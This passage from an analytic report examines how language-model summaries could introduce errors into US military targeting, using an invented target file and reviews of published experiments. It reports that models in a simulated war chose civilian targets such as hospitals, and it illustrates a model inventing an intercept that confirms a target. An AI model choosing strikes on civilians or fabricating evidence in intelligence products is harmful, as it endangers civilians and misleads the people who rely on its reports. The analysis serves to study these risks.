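The country a model is told to represent can also affect its responses. Elbaum and Panter describe an experiment in which Jensen and colleagues gave seven models 400 geopolitical scenarios and varied the country the model represented. The models' responses were most aggressive when they represented the United States or the United Kingdom. Responses also differed a great deal between models, even with the temperature at zero.

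### Choosing strikes in a simulated war

In one public experiment, reported in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had three language models choose what to attack in a simulated crisis built around air strikes. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1.

In each run, a single model played six unnamed countries over 14 turns. For each country on each turn, the model received profiles of all six and a summary of recent events, wrote private reasoning, and picked up to three actions from a menu of 30. Fifteen of the actions were strikes, with five on military targets such as an airbase, five on "dual-use" targets that serve both civilians and armed forces, such as a power station, and five on civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp. The rest included diplomacy, cyber operations and signalling. Each model played ten runs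 set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East. The scenario was otherwise the same.

Drinkall used four measures. The civilian target rate is the average number of strikes per run on purely civilian targets. Such strikes breach the legal principle of distinction, which requires forces to tell civilian objects from military ones. The dual-use target rate is the same average for dual-use targets, which can be lawful to strike but call for careful judgement about civilian harm. The other two measures use an expected number of civilian casualties for each kind of target, averaged from three real incidents: 5 for a bridge on a supply route, 30 for a railway station, 210 for a hospital and 221 for a residential city. One measure averages these values over all the civilian and dual-use strikes a model chose, and the other takes the highest value in each run.

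| Result | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one civilian strike | about two-thirds | about one-third | about one-sixth |
| Civilian strikes per run | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per run | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Expected casualties per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| The same, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

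All three models chose civilian targets in some runs. The counts cover all six countries, which together could take up to 252 actions per run, so even Llama's 3.47 civilian strikes were at most about 1.4% of the available actions. Dual-use strikes were far more common.

Llama's runs were clearly more likely than GPT-4o's or Gemini's to include at least one civilian strike. For the number of civilian strikes, only the difference between Llama and Gemini remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Dual-use targeting did not differ significantly between the models. Llama scored significantly higher than GPT-4o on both casualty measures, but the comparisons with Gemini were inconclusive.

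Expected harm per strike also rose as the crisis went on, from an average of 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The trend was significant for each model. A single-question test would miss such a trend, which matters for any system that makes a long sequence of decisions.

The regional results were mostly not significant, and region had no detectable effect on civilian strikes. A few differences appeared in dual-use targeting. Gemini chose 1.82 times as many dual-use strikes in the Middle East as in the South China Sea, and 1.56 times as many in Eastern Europe. Llama chose 1.48 times as many in Eastern Europe as in the South China Sea. With only ten runs per model and region, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate bias, and therefore doesn't show that the models treat regions alike. Drinkall also left the countries unnamed to isolate the effect of region, so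 the experiment couldn't detect the kind of country effect that Jensen and colleagues found.

Drinkall acknowledges several weaknesses. Half the options on the menu are strikes, which may itself encourage aggression. The casualty values rest on a handful of incidents and are useful only for comparing models. No human group played the same scenario, so the results can't show whether people would have done better.

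For targeting staff, the bigger limitation is that the experiment tests how models choose strikes, not how they summarise intelligence. The menu labelled the hospital as a hospital, but in the errors that matter most for a target folder, the label is wrong and everyone who relies on it believes the site is military. A model that never picked a hospital from Drinkall's menu could still describe one as a command post in a summary. All three models have also been superseded, so their individual scores are weak evidence about what Maven runs now. The finding most likely to last is that models behaved differently when given identical scenarios, which supports testing each new model before staff use it.

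### The US standard for analytic writing

The obvious way to judge a model's intelligence summaries is against Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), the US standard for analytic writing. The directive governs how analysts produce their work and how evaluators judge it. Its current text is in *Analytic Standards* (2022), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies.

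Several of the directive's nine "tradecraft standards" address ways that summaries fail. Analysts must describe the quality and credibility of their sources, express and explain uncertainty, and keep the underlying information separate from their own assumptions and judgements. They must also consider alternatives and explain how a judgement has changed since earlier reports. The directive defines "likely" as a probability of 55% to 80% and "very likely" as 80% to 95%, so a model that swaps one phrase for the other to make the prose smoother has changed the assessment.

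Evaluators grade a sample of each agency's reports on a four-point scale for every standard (National Intelligence University, 2024). The same scale could in principle be applied to summaries written by a model, but no public test appears to have scored current models this way. The intelligence staff of a US Air Force wing raised the problem as a research question in Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*. They describe models that retrieve documents before answering as "exceptionally good" at quick overviews, then ask how to verify that the results comply with ICD 203.

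A Belfer Center (2024) report examined whether AI can meet two of the standards, on separating information from judgement and on alternatives. It also called for the directive to be updated to make clear who owns an analysis that a machine helped write. In target briefs, the standards apply to a summary if it counts as an analytic product, and someone is then answerable for each hedge. But the standards may not apply if staff treat the summary as just a way to navigate the folder, even though a commander may read nothing else.

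Testing a model against ICD 203 would be difficult because people have to do the grading. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* identifies three assumptions behind confidence in the directive: that different evaluators can apply the standards consistently, that high marks go with good reasoning, and that good reasoning goes with accurate judgements. If the first is wrong, a model's score will depend partly on who graded it. A tester could partly avoid this problem by planting known facts and caveats in invented reports and counting how many the summary includes. Other fields already have benchmarks based on the documents their professionals use. Artificial Analysis lists one that uses long, fragmented medical records, where the model has to combine information from many documents, much as it would with a target folder.

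The Pentagon may have run tests like these on classified material, but if so, it hasn't published the results. The public figures give outsiders a range too wide to be a useful estimate. If a model wrote one summary for each of 5,000 targets a day, a disputed figure for the number processed, about 30 to 35 summaries a day would contain an unsupported statement at Vectara's best rates. At the GDP.pdf failure rate, more than 3,300 would omit or misstate at least one point that experts had specified. Neither rate was measured on target folders.

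An average error rate would also hide clusters of errors. If 40 folders draw on the same ambiguous report, a model may misread it the same way in all 40, and the summaries will then seem to confirm one another.

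## Where in the targeting cycle can these errors enter?

An error can enter the targeting cycle wherever staff have a language model write or summarize text. Phase 2, target development, has the most points where errors can enter, because all the later phases use the descriptions that analysts write there. A small invented file shows what the errors look like and how far they can spread through the later phases.

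### An invented target file

The town, the building and all the reports in this example are fictional. Staff have listed a two-storey building on Mill Road, in the town of Torvale, as a military communications workshop. On 1 October 2026 its file contains five notes:

| Note | Date | Content |
|---|---|---|
| A, imagery analyst | 12 June 2022 | Two-storey building on Mill Road, Torvale, with two masts on the roof. Possibly a military communications workshop. |
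| B, human source | 3 September 2022 | Army signals staff repair field radios in the Mill Road building in Torvale. |
| C, allied patrol | 20 August 2026 | Six army lorries unloaded radio sets at a depot on Mill Road, Torvale Cross. |
| D, local news site | 2 September 2026 | Army radios from across the district go to Torvale for repair. No source given. |
| E, two other news sites | 3 and 5 September 2026 | Reprints of the article in note D. |

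Torvale Cross is a village 30 kilometres from Torvale. In this invented world, the army left the Torvale building in 2023 and a technical college now holds classes there. The file has no record of the college.

An analyst asks a language model to summarise the file and rank the building among 60 candidate targets. The model returns five sentences:

> The building on Mill Road, Torvale, is a military communications workshop. Army signals staff repair field radios there. In August 2026, six army lorries delivered radio sets to the site. An intercepted call of 14 September 2026 confirms its function. The building ranks 9th of 60 because several recent reports support its importance.

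Each sentence contains one planted error, in this order: the dropped caveat, the stale fact, the wrong merge, the invented fact and the skewed ranking. Staff expect to have resources for 20 targets, so 9th place puts the building well within the cutoff. If the model had counted the news article only once, the building would have ranked 34th.

### How each error arises

The **dropped caveat** is the change from "possibly" in note A to "is" in the summary. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase or rewrite single sentences from science papers and radiology reports. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the expressed certainty as to lower it. In one case, a radiologist had listed lung disease as a possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone, and the model's paraphrase attributed the space to the disease. The exact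 rates are uncertain because another model judged the changes, and people often disagree about how certain a sentence sounds. People also overstate claims, and earlier research estimated that media coverage overstates around 30% of scientific findings.

Doubt recorded in a target folder can also be lost if a model receives analysts' free-text entries without their confidence levels. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), an older public version of the US instruction, requires analysts to set a confidence level for each of these entries, which it calls "remarks". If they don't, the database fills in "Truth Cannot Be Judged".

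The **stale fact** comes from note B, which was true in 2022. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 cases in which an official source had reversed earlier guidance in medicine, law, software or platform policy. Models answered each question first without documents, then with one outdated document. GPT-5.5 got 83 medical answers right without documents, and the outdated document overturned 74 of them. A model has no prior knowledge of a workshop in Torvale, so it has even less basis for rejecting an old note.

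In 50 of the cases, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document the same and changed only the date on which the model had to answer, so that the guidance was sometimes still in force and sometimes not. The models adjusted only slightly. When the researchers also stated when the guidance had stopped applying, the larger models switched to the right answer almost every time. Such an end date is hard to supply in targeting, because an analyst who sees radio repairs in a building can't know when they will end.

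The date in a target folder can also mislead. Each remark includes a "date of last information", which the 2016 standards define as the date someone created or revised the remark. An analyst who rewrites note B in October 2026 therefore gives a four-year-old observation a new date.

The **wrong merge** attaches the lorries at Torvale Cross to the building in Torvale. This error can start before the language model writes anything, because many systems first search for relevant documents by converting texts into lists of numbers and picking the closest matches. Horde-Vo, Duckham and He (2026), in *Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?*, tested five such programs on place names and found that they often made very large location errors. In one search for places connected with Australia, a program ranked Nelson, in New Zealand, above every major Australian city. Searching by country,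 then province, then city improved the rough location but gave limited help at the local scale, where Torvale and Torvale Cross differ.

Models can also mistake two separate entries for one. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (August 2026) gives the example of two Italian noblewomen named Eleonora Gonzaga, who lived about a century apart but became one person in a database that a model had built. Merging records is an ordinary part of targeting. The 2016 standards tell staff who find duplicate records of one installation to get them consolidated. *AutoOntic* (2026), which describes a system for building databases of linked facts, includes an instruction to keep entries separate when in doubt, because "a wrong merge destroys two entities permanently". In the Torvale example, a wrong merge gives Torvale evidence it shouldn't have, and the depot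 at Torvale Cross, which may be a real military site, loses its only report.

The **invented fact** is the intercepted call, which appears nowhere in the file. It takes the place of the confirming report that a target file would often cite. In the official sample folder, the source entry consists of a report's serial number, originator and date, so a made-up entry looks exactly like a real one until somebody tries to open the report.

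Three copies of one news article cause the **skewed ranking**. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) gave four models false claims about invented people and asked whether each claim was true. Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims with one supporting report and 71% with three identical reports from different outlets. For phi4, the share rose from 21% to 90%. Both models accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% with a single report, so its share had little room to rise.

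A note explaining that all the copies came from one wire story reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance to zero but made no significant difference to Llama 3.2 or phi4. Such notes may also have a drawback, because *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) reports that an instruction about shared sources can make a model give less weight to evidence that isn't a copy.

The way software divides a text into records can change how much weight a model gives it. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) presented the same 160 words from one source as either one record or four. Splitting the text raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points across four small models. Combining four separate sources into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points. These experiments measured belief in a claim or a choice between two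 answers, and nobody has published a similar test on a target list. But a model that gives extra weight to repeated text when judging a claim could plausibly do the same when ranking targets.

Target folders repeat information by design. In the official sample, the agency that maintains the facility's record explains why the facility matters, and the targeting staff's remark on its significance repeats most of that explanation word for word, so the two entries reflect only one judgement.

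### Errors the model creates and errors it passes on

The model created all five planted errors. Someone with the notes could find four of them by comparing sentences, and could at least suspect the fifth, the ranking, after noticing that notes D and E are the same article.

The omission of the college is an error in the data. Nobody recorded the college, so even a perfect summary would leave it out, and rereading the file won't reveal it. Someone has to look at the building again or consult a source outside the file.

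Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, argue that public debate about the Minab school strike has focused too much on whether an AI system misidentified the school. In their view, AI carried faulty intelligence into operational decisions at unprecedented speed and scale, but did not necessarily create it. They rely on press and documentary accounts because the Pentagon had issued no official statement when they wrote. The distinction between creating an error and passing one on holds whatever investigators find about Minab, because a more accurate model would create fewer errors but would not update old records.

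The two kinds of error also interact. From a faithful summary of the Torvale file, a reader would learn that the building was possibly a workshop in June 2022, that one source reported repairs there that September, and that no later first-hand report concerns this building. The reader might well ask for a new look at the building, and so discover the college. When the model removes the "possibly" and the dates, it also removes the reader's reasons to doubt the data.

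People can introduce contradictions into a folder themselves. The official sample places one facility about 37 kilometres west-northwest of "Main City" in one remark and 32.7 kilometres north-northeast of it in another. The data are made up, so this is probably careless editing. But a model that condensed the folder and kept only one location would hide the contradiction and make that location look certain.

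### Following the errors through the six phases

No public data show which errors occur in which phase. The likely errors below are inferences from the kind of text each phase uses and from the experiments above.

In **phase 1**, staff might have a model condense the commander's objectives and guidance into a checklist, or into the instructions for a later ranking. The main danger is that the model drops a condition. Suppose the guidance gives priority to "workshops that currently support air defence units" but the checklist has only "communications workshops". The Torvale building then qualifies, although nothing in its file connects it with air defence or shows that it is still in use. Target developers apply the checklist to every nomination, so one dropped condition can affect the whole target list.

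**Phase 2** contains the most free text. The 2016 standards require remarks on what a target does, how to recognise it, why it matters to the adversary and which parts it needs to work. A model could draft any of these remarks from source reports, and stale and invented facts are both likely. If the model leaves out a civilian use, the folder will not show that the site is dual-use.

The "expectation statement" needs particular care. In it, staff predict how much the adversary's system would weaken if the target stopped working, how long recovery would take and how the adversary would respond. In the official sample, losing the facility would cut early-warning radar capability by 15%, and recovery would take three to six weeks. A model can easily produce figures like these without any analysis, and because they are predictions, a reviewer may find no source report to check them against.

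Phase 2 also includes consolidating records, where a wrong merge is most likely, and ranking targets. The remarks then go to the validation board, and the ranking goes to the staff who draft the prioritised list, along with any errors they contain. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, poor target development can lead to misidentified targets, wrong priorities, badly chosen aimpoints or weapons, and skewed battle damage assessment. Mistakes in phase 2 can therefore affect every later phase.

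A model in **phase 3** might recommend a weapon and a unit to deliver it, or write the explanation for a recommendation that other software has calculated. The wrong merge matters most in this phase. If the merged record contains the dimensions of the Torvale Cross depot, weapons specialists may plan for a large single-storey shed when the real target is a two-storey building on a town street, even if their calculations are correct.

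Models can also introduce errors by shortening standard phrases. When no intelligence agency submits concerns about collateral damage during vetting, the folder includes a line recording that fact. If a model shortens the line to "no collateral damage concerns", as it might, the staff who estimate civilian harm, and later the commander, could mistake the absence of a reply for a finding that there are no concerns.

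In **phase 4**, staff condense the folder into a target brief and often condense the brief into a slide. They can lose a caveat at either step. When Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase radiology sentences repeatedly, one Claude 4.5 model had raised the certainty in 20% of them after the first paraphrase and 40% after the fifth. For science sentences, most of the change came in the first paraphrase, so the pattern may depend on the material.

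Condensing also removes details that someone filed in the wrong place. In the official sample, the possibility that up to six civilians work at the site between 08:00 and 16:00 appears in an "analytical comments" remark, which isn't required for vetting. A model that has to fit the folder on one slide could easily leave it out. The commander would then choose a time of attack without that information, and the tasking order would include the chosen time.

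**Phase 5** starts with orders. The air tasking order has a rigid format with little room for free text, which limits what a model could invent. The accompanying "special instructions" are often written in prose, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco suggest that generative AI could help write them. A model might also summarise what has changed since the commander's approval. The most likely error there is a stale fact, because an old report can look like an update. The mission planner and the aircrew read this text next. Earlier errors reach them in a different form. For example, the wrong merge from phase 2 may now be a target type or a set of coordinates, so they have no sentence to question.

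After the strike, in **phase 6**, a model might combine mission reports and imagery notes into a damage summary. A pilot's "possible secondary explosion" could become "secondary explosions confirmed stored equipment", which drops a caveat and invents a conclusion. The assessment also takes its description of the building from the target folder. Folders can list what analysts should look for after an attack, and the official sample includes damage to any building and people leaving the site. At Torvale, a collapsed roof and people running out would fit both a workshop and a college. The analyst who recommends whether to attack again reads the summary, and the author of the next target folder may read it too.

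### How an error becomes harder to see

A summary meant to guide readers to the sources can end up replacing them. The commander sees a slide based on a brief, and the brief's author may have read only the model's summary. Woodcock and Dorsey add that integrated software makes it hard for operators to examine where data came from, because one screen hides many layers of processing.

Asking a second model which points matter may not reveal what a summary wrongly left out. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compared how 18 models ranked the importance of every sentence in 120 web documents with the passages readers had marked. The models agreed with each other but not with the readers. Web readers aren't intelligence analysts, but the result is a reason not to treat agreement between models as proof that a summary kept the right things.

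The problem gets worse when someone files the summary. Suppose the Torvale summary enters the database as a report with its own serial number. A month later, another analyst asks for everything on Mill Road and receives the original notes plus this report, which states without qualification that the building is a workshop and mentions an intercepted call confirming it. A second model summarising these documents can cite a real report for the invented call. Because the first model's error is now in the data, the second model can repeat it even if it summarises perfectly.

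Some machine-written intelligence already circulates as a finished product. Freedberg (2025) reported in Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency puts a standard border around its AI-generated products with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). The label shows the first reader that a machine made the product, but it protects later readers only if anyone who quotes the product in another document keeps the label.

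Software that looks for duplicates may not recognise a filed summary as a copy. Metales and colleagues tested a standard detector that compares wording. It linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the 200 articles that a language model had reworded. Such a detector would treat the Torvale summary as a separate report. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) argues similarly that three AI agents working as a team may supply much less independent information than one would expect from three messages if they share a model, a set of documents or an intermediate text.

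Someone reading a ranked target list sees the 20 targets above the cut line and perhaps a sentence of explanation for each. The targets below it get little attention, so perhaps nobody will ask why the Torvale Cross depot came 52nd after its only report was attached to another building. Late corrections are also difficult. In the 72-hour air planning cycle, staff lock the prioritised list 36 hours before the day of the strikes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe how adding a target after that forces changes to aircraft, crews and refuelling throughout the plan.

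### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

Deliberate targeting gives an error more opportunities to spread. Over weeks or months, staff may file, reuse and rewrite the same description several times, and each version can lose details. But more people work on the target, and they have time to read the target folder.

In dynamic targeting, information is rewritten fewer times and fewer people read it. A live video feed can show where a vehicle is now, which reduces the risk of using an out-of-date location, but it may not show what a building is for. Suppose a drone crew sees lorries outside a building on Mill Road in Torvale, and an officer asks a model what is known about the site. If the model draws on the Torvale Cross report, the lorries seem to confirm it. A wrong merge is probably the most dangerous error here, because the model's answer may go straight to the person who approves the attack.

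Some targets fit neither procedure. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe commanders who want dozens of already planned targets struck within 24 to 48 hours, which is too many targets for the few aircraft on alert and too little time for the normal cycle. Staff would be reusing old target folders in a hurry, and the quickest way to review them would be to read a model's summary. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that in a crisis, forces may also attack targets that never went through full development or vetting. The model's text might then be the fullest description of the target that anyone has.

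### Who reads the output next?

| Phase | Model task | Likely error | Next person to read the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives and guidance | Condense guidance into a checklist | Dropped caveat | Target developer |
| 2. Target development | Describe function and significance | Invented fact or stale fact | Vetting analyst, or the validation board if nobody requests vetting |
| 2. Target development | Consolidate records | Wrong merge | Analyst completing the target folder |
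| 2. Prioritisation | Rank candidate targets | Skewed ranking | Staff officer drafting the prioritised list |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Recommend a weapon and a unit | Wrong merge, carried over from phase 2 | Weapons specialist and collateral damage analyst |
| 4. Commander's decision | Write the target brief and slides | Dropped caveat | Commander |
| 5. Planning and execution | Summarise changes and draft special instructions | Stale fact | Mission planner and aircrew |
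| 6. Assessment | Summarise mission reports and damage | Dropped caveat or invented fact | Analyst recommending whether to attack again |
| Dynamic targeting | Answer an urgent question about a site | Wrong merge | Officer approving the attack |

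## Which errors would vetting and validation catch?

Vetting could catch four of the five planted errors in the Torvale file if the reviewing agencies read the original reports instead of judging the model's wording. Validation would probably pass the building with all five errors in place, because the validation board considers whether the building described in the folder is a proper target, and the Torvale folder describes the building falsely.

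### How the two reviews work

The most detailed public rules are in the 2016 standards from the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before either review, the joint force's staff check that the folder meets the intermediate standard and that the analyst has documented it properly. They return weak folders with detailed feedback. The Torvale folder would probably pass this check, since false text can fill a required field.

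The sourcing rules offer more protection. Analysts must record the serial numbers of source documents in the database. They must put material that has no serial number, such as drone video and tactical intelligence, in the folder so that the vetting agencies can review all the material supporting the target. An agency should therefore be able to read the sources instead of relying on a summary.

The joint force then sends a vetting request to the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. Other bodies can join by invitation, but the joint force doesn't need their votes. If the target lies in another command's area, that command votes too. Agencies normally have 10 working days to reply. Staff can ask for an answer within 48 hours, or sooner, if they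 explain the urgency. A session should cover about 20 targets.

The agencies check nine elements: the target's identity, location, function code, description, role for the adversary, significance, component parts, expectation statement and sourcing. Each agency votes on accuracy within its own discipline, using the intelligence it produces. Nobody may change the target intelligence during the session, so every agency votes on the same text.

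| Vote | When an agency uses it |
|---|---|
| Concur | It agrees with the description of the target |
| Concur with comments | It agrees but notes minor errors or has something to add |
| Nonconcur | It disagrees, and must give its reasons |
| Abstain | It has no expertise or no intelligence with which to check, and must say so |

Staff may not record a missing vote as an abstention. They must follow up with the agency, document their efforts, record the vote as "not received" and brief the commander or whoever validates the target.

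Operations and legal staff are responsible for validation. A legal adviser recommends whether the target is valid under the law of war and what restrictions should apply. The commander decides, or delegates the decision to a general or admiral, typically the head of operations. The decision to put a target on the joint or restricted target list validates it for planning, and a later decision to put it on the prioritised list validates it for attack.

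A validated target can also expire, because each joint force limits how old the supporting intelligence can be. Once a target passes that limit, staff take it off the list and should have it vetted and validated again before it returns. Within the limit, they should request new vetting only if someone has observed a significant change in what the target does. At Torvale, nobody has recorded a first-hand look at the building since 2022, so nobody has observed a change, and only the age limit could force a new review.

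### Is vetting a standard step or an optional one?

Vetting is optional in the newest publicly available text. The 2016 standards list it as the third of eight steps and state that its importance "cannot be overstated", but they also let commanders skip it, although doing so increases risk, possibly significantly. The 2018 text reserves vetting for high-risk targets, which made skipping it the default for most others.

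Press accounts of vetting differ partly because they describe different texts. According to Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online*, which covers the 2016 standards, a target must be vetted before the intelligence agencies approve it. That is correct, but the commander doesn't need their approval. In the 2018 text, the agencies' responses are meant to clarify risk and uncertainty, "not to reduce or share in the risk of a strike". The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, a 2026 article summarising a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, calls vetting optional, which matches the 2018 text.

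In practice, commanders may follow a stricter standard than the written rule. A former senior intelligence official told the newspaper that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the attacks on Iran, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether the review included vetting. The current version of the standards, which is restricted, may have changed the default again. Doctrine on vetting has changed before, as an earlier edition of the Department of Defense's joint publication lists vetting as a new addition to target development.

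Because vetting is optional, commanders have to recognise that a target is high-risk before they can request vetting for it. The clues are details like a "possibly" or an old date, and the Torvale summary contains neither. If the model writing the folder drops such caveats, a doubtful target is less likely to reach the agencies that could restore them.

Vetting may also miss errors that a model introduces when it summarizes the folder for the target brief. Agencies vet the folder in phase 2 and component staff write the brief in phase 4, so the agencies may already have voted on a sound folder. They should get another chance to raise concerns before the commander decides, but the 2018 text doesn't describe this as a check of the brief against the folder.

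### Running the five errors through both reviews

Unless a model's text contradicts itself, a reviewer can find an error in it only by consulting something the model did not write, such as a source report, a new photograph or the reviewer's own knowledge of the town. This claim rests on reasoning, not on an experimental result. If two sentences in a summary contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, but the reviewer still needs a source to learn which. The sentences in the Torvale summary support one another, so a reviewer could reread it many times and find nothing wrong.

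| Planted error | Would vetting catch it? | What would reveal it | Would validation catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | Probably | A search for the intercept report | Unlikely |
| Dropped caveat | Possibly | Note A | Only if someone reads a vetting comment |
| Stale fact | Possibly | The date on note B, then a recent image | Unlikely |
| Wrong merge | Less likely | Note C | Unlikely |
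| Skewed ranking | No | A comparison with other targets | Unlikely |

These are judgements about an invented file, and they assume that the agencies take the sourcing element seriously.

The **invented fact** is the easiest to catch. An NSA analyst who looks for the intercepted call of 14 September will find no such report, and the agency can vote nonconcur. But the analyst may instead search for anything the agency holds on the building, find nothing and abstain, as the rules allow. The abstention would look routine, so the error would be caught only if someone in the joint force noticed that the agency has no intelligence on a building whose folder cites an intercept.

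An imagery analyst who reopens note A will see the **dropped caveat** at once, but the voting options don't fit this error well. An agency that still believes the building is probably a workshop objects only to the certainty of the description, so it is likely to vote "concur with comments", which a tally counts as agreement. The validation board then learns of the missing "possibly" only if somebody reads the comment.

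Note B shows that the evidence for the **stale fact** dates from 2022, but not that the army has left. If the CIA supplied the report, it can truthfully confirm that its source described radio repairs. To learn about the college, an agency needs newer information, such as a recent satellite image or a local record.

Two of the other errors prevent the age limit from helping here. The last genuine first-hand report on the building is from September 2022, so any limit shorter than four years should take the target off the list. But in the summary, lorries deliver radios in August 2026 and a call confirms the building's function in September, so anyone who checks those dates will conclude that the folder is up to date.

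The **wrong merge** can pass the checks that seem designed to catch it. Vetting covers identity and location, and the 2016 standards require each target to be a unique entity that analysts can distinguish from others. The Torvale building is unique and its coordinates are correct, but some of the evidence belongs to another place. To see that, a reviewer must open the patrol report and read the words "Torvale Cross". Each of the four agencies votes on its own intelligence, and perhaps none of them produced that report, since allied troops wrote it.

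Vetting does not cover the **skewed ranking**. An agency can object that the folder overstates a target's significance, but rank is not one of the nine elements, and staff decide the final order after validation.

Checking another source is necessary but may not be enough, because that source can contain the same mistake. The Decoder reports that some US target data on Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old, and that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative target database. A reviewer could therefore check a record that no model has written or edited and find the same outdated entry, or never see the record that would correct it. A reviewer could also mistake the model's own summary for a separate source once somebody has filed it with a serial number.

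The agencies' checks are even less independent if they use language models to search their own files. Their reports would still be independent of the folder, but a model that misreads a type of sentence when writing the folder may misread it again when checking.

### Why validation can pass a false description

The validation board reads in the summary that the building is a military communications workshop in current use. A military workshop can be a lawful target. If the commander's guidance also gives priority to military communications, and the rules of engagement allow attacks on such sites, the board can answer yes to every question it has to ask. Those answers are consistent with the summary, but they are wrong because the building is actually the college on Mill Road.

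A board member could usefully ask how old the evidence is or ask to see the intercept, but would then be doing the work of vetting. Validation otherwise applies objectives and law to facts that somebody else has supplied.

The strike on the girls' school in Minab has prompted the same criticism. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* argues that a legal review based on an outdated Defense Intelligence Agency classification would not have exposed the error, and treats this as a failure of the system more than of any one lawyer. It also reads US doctrine as requiring targeting officers to review intelligence from all sources instead of accepting a label inherited from a database. This duty is a safeguard, but officers have to open the sources to fulfil it, and a clear, confident summary gives them less reason to do so.

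According to a letter published by Senator Kaine's office, the school "continued to be revalidated" as a target after an analyst had raised concerns in 2019. Repeating validation adds no evidence for a target if each review starts from the same description.

The commander also has to act on any doubts that reach headquarters. Common Dreams, citing CNN's sources, reports that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated target data shortly before the Minab strike. A nonconcur vote wouldn't have stopped them either.

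Dynamic targeting relies even more on validation, because it may be the only one of the two reviews that an unexpected target receives. In the 2018 text, the "target" step begins with operations staff checking "vetted entities" against the commander's guidance, but an unexpected target found that morning is unlikely to have been vetted. Even expedited vetting has a 48-hour deadline, twice the usual 24-hour execution period, although staff can request a faster answer.

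Validation still catches mistakes that vetting doesn't cover. An accurate folder can describe a target that doesn't serve the commander's objectives, or one that forces may attack only under certain restrictions. If the Torvale folder had mentioned the college, the legal adviser would have had good reason to object.

### How much does a second review add?

The figures in this example are illustrative, since the US military has not published real ones. Suppose staff prepare 1,000 target files and 3% contain a serious error, so 30 files are wrong. A review that catches 70% of them finds 21 and leaves 9. If a second, independent review catches 70% of those 9, about 3 wrong files remain:

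1,000 × 0.03 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7

If the second reviewer only rereads the same summary and finds nothing new, all 9 errors remain, even though two reviewers have signed every file.

A second review helps only by catching errors that the first one missed, so its overall catch rate can be misleading. If each reviewer catches 70% of 30 errors, but both catch the same 21, the second review adds nothing.

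Reviewers who never confer can still miss the same errors, because some errors are harder to find. For example, 15 of the 30 wrong files might contain an easy error, such as an invented report number, which each reviewer catches 95% of the time. The other 15 might contain a hard one, such as a wrong merge, which each catches 45% of the time. The average catch rate is still 70%. After both reviews, hardly any easy errors remain, but between 4 and 5 hard ones do, compared with the total of about 3 from the simple calculation.

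| Illustrative case | Wrong files left, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Two independent reviews, each catching 70% | 2.7 |
| Two separate reviews, with half the errors hard to find | 4.6 |
| One effective review, then a rereading of the summary | 9 |
| Vetting for only 200 of the 1,000 files, then a validation that finds no factual errors | 25.8 |

The last case is the closest to the 2018 doctrine, although 200 is an arbitrary number. If the errors are spread evenly, only 6 of the 30 wrong files go to the agencies, which catch about 4. Commanders may do better by picking the riskiest files. If the 200 they pick include half the wrong ones, 19.5 wrong files remain after the agencies' checks. But a summary without caveats makes the riskiest files harder to identify.

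Vetting all 1,000 files would take 50 sessions of 20 targets each. The agencies could spread them over months of planning before a war, but would struggle to fit them in during one. At the disputed rate of 5,000 targets a day, they would need 250 sessions every day.

### Why reviewing one target at a time misses a bias

Some model errors don't make any single target's file false. Suppose staff have a model rank 60 valid military targets of equal value, with resources to strike only 20. News sites have repeatedly reprinted articles about 30 of the targets and have hardly mentioned the other 30. An unbiased ranking would put about 10 targets from each group in the top 20, but the model gives extra weight to repeated text and puts 15 heavily reported targets there.

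A reviewer who opens any of those 15 files finds a real military site, accurate sources and a plausible reason for its rank, so there is nothing to correct. The evidence of bias is the 15-to-5 split between the two groups, which doesn't appear in any single file. A random choice of 20 targets would include 15 or more from the heavily reported group only about 6 times in 1,000, so anyone who compared the groups would have good reason to suspect the ranking.

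More careful reviewers would not fix this, because they would not be looking for a pattern across targets. Vetting agencies vote on each target separately. The board that approves the prioritised list sees the targets together, but it normally compares their military value and has no reason to count how often each one appeared in the news. Finding the pattern would take a comparison designed for the purpose, such as an audit across many targets.

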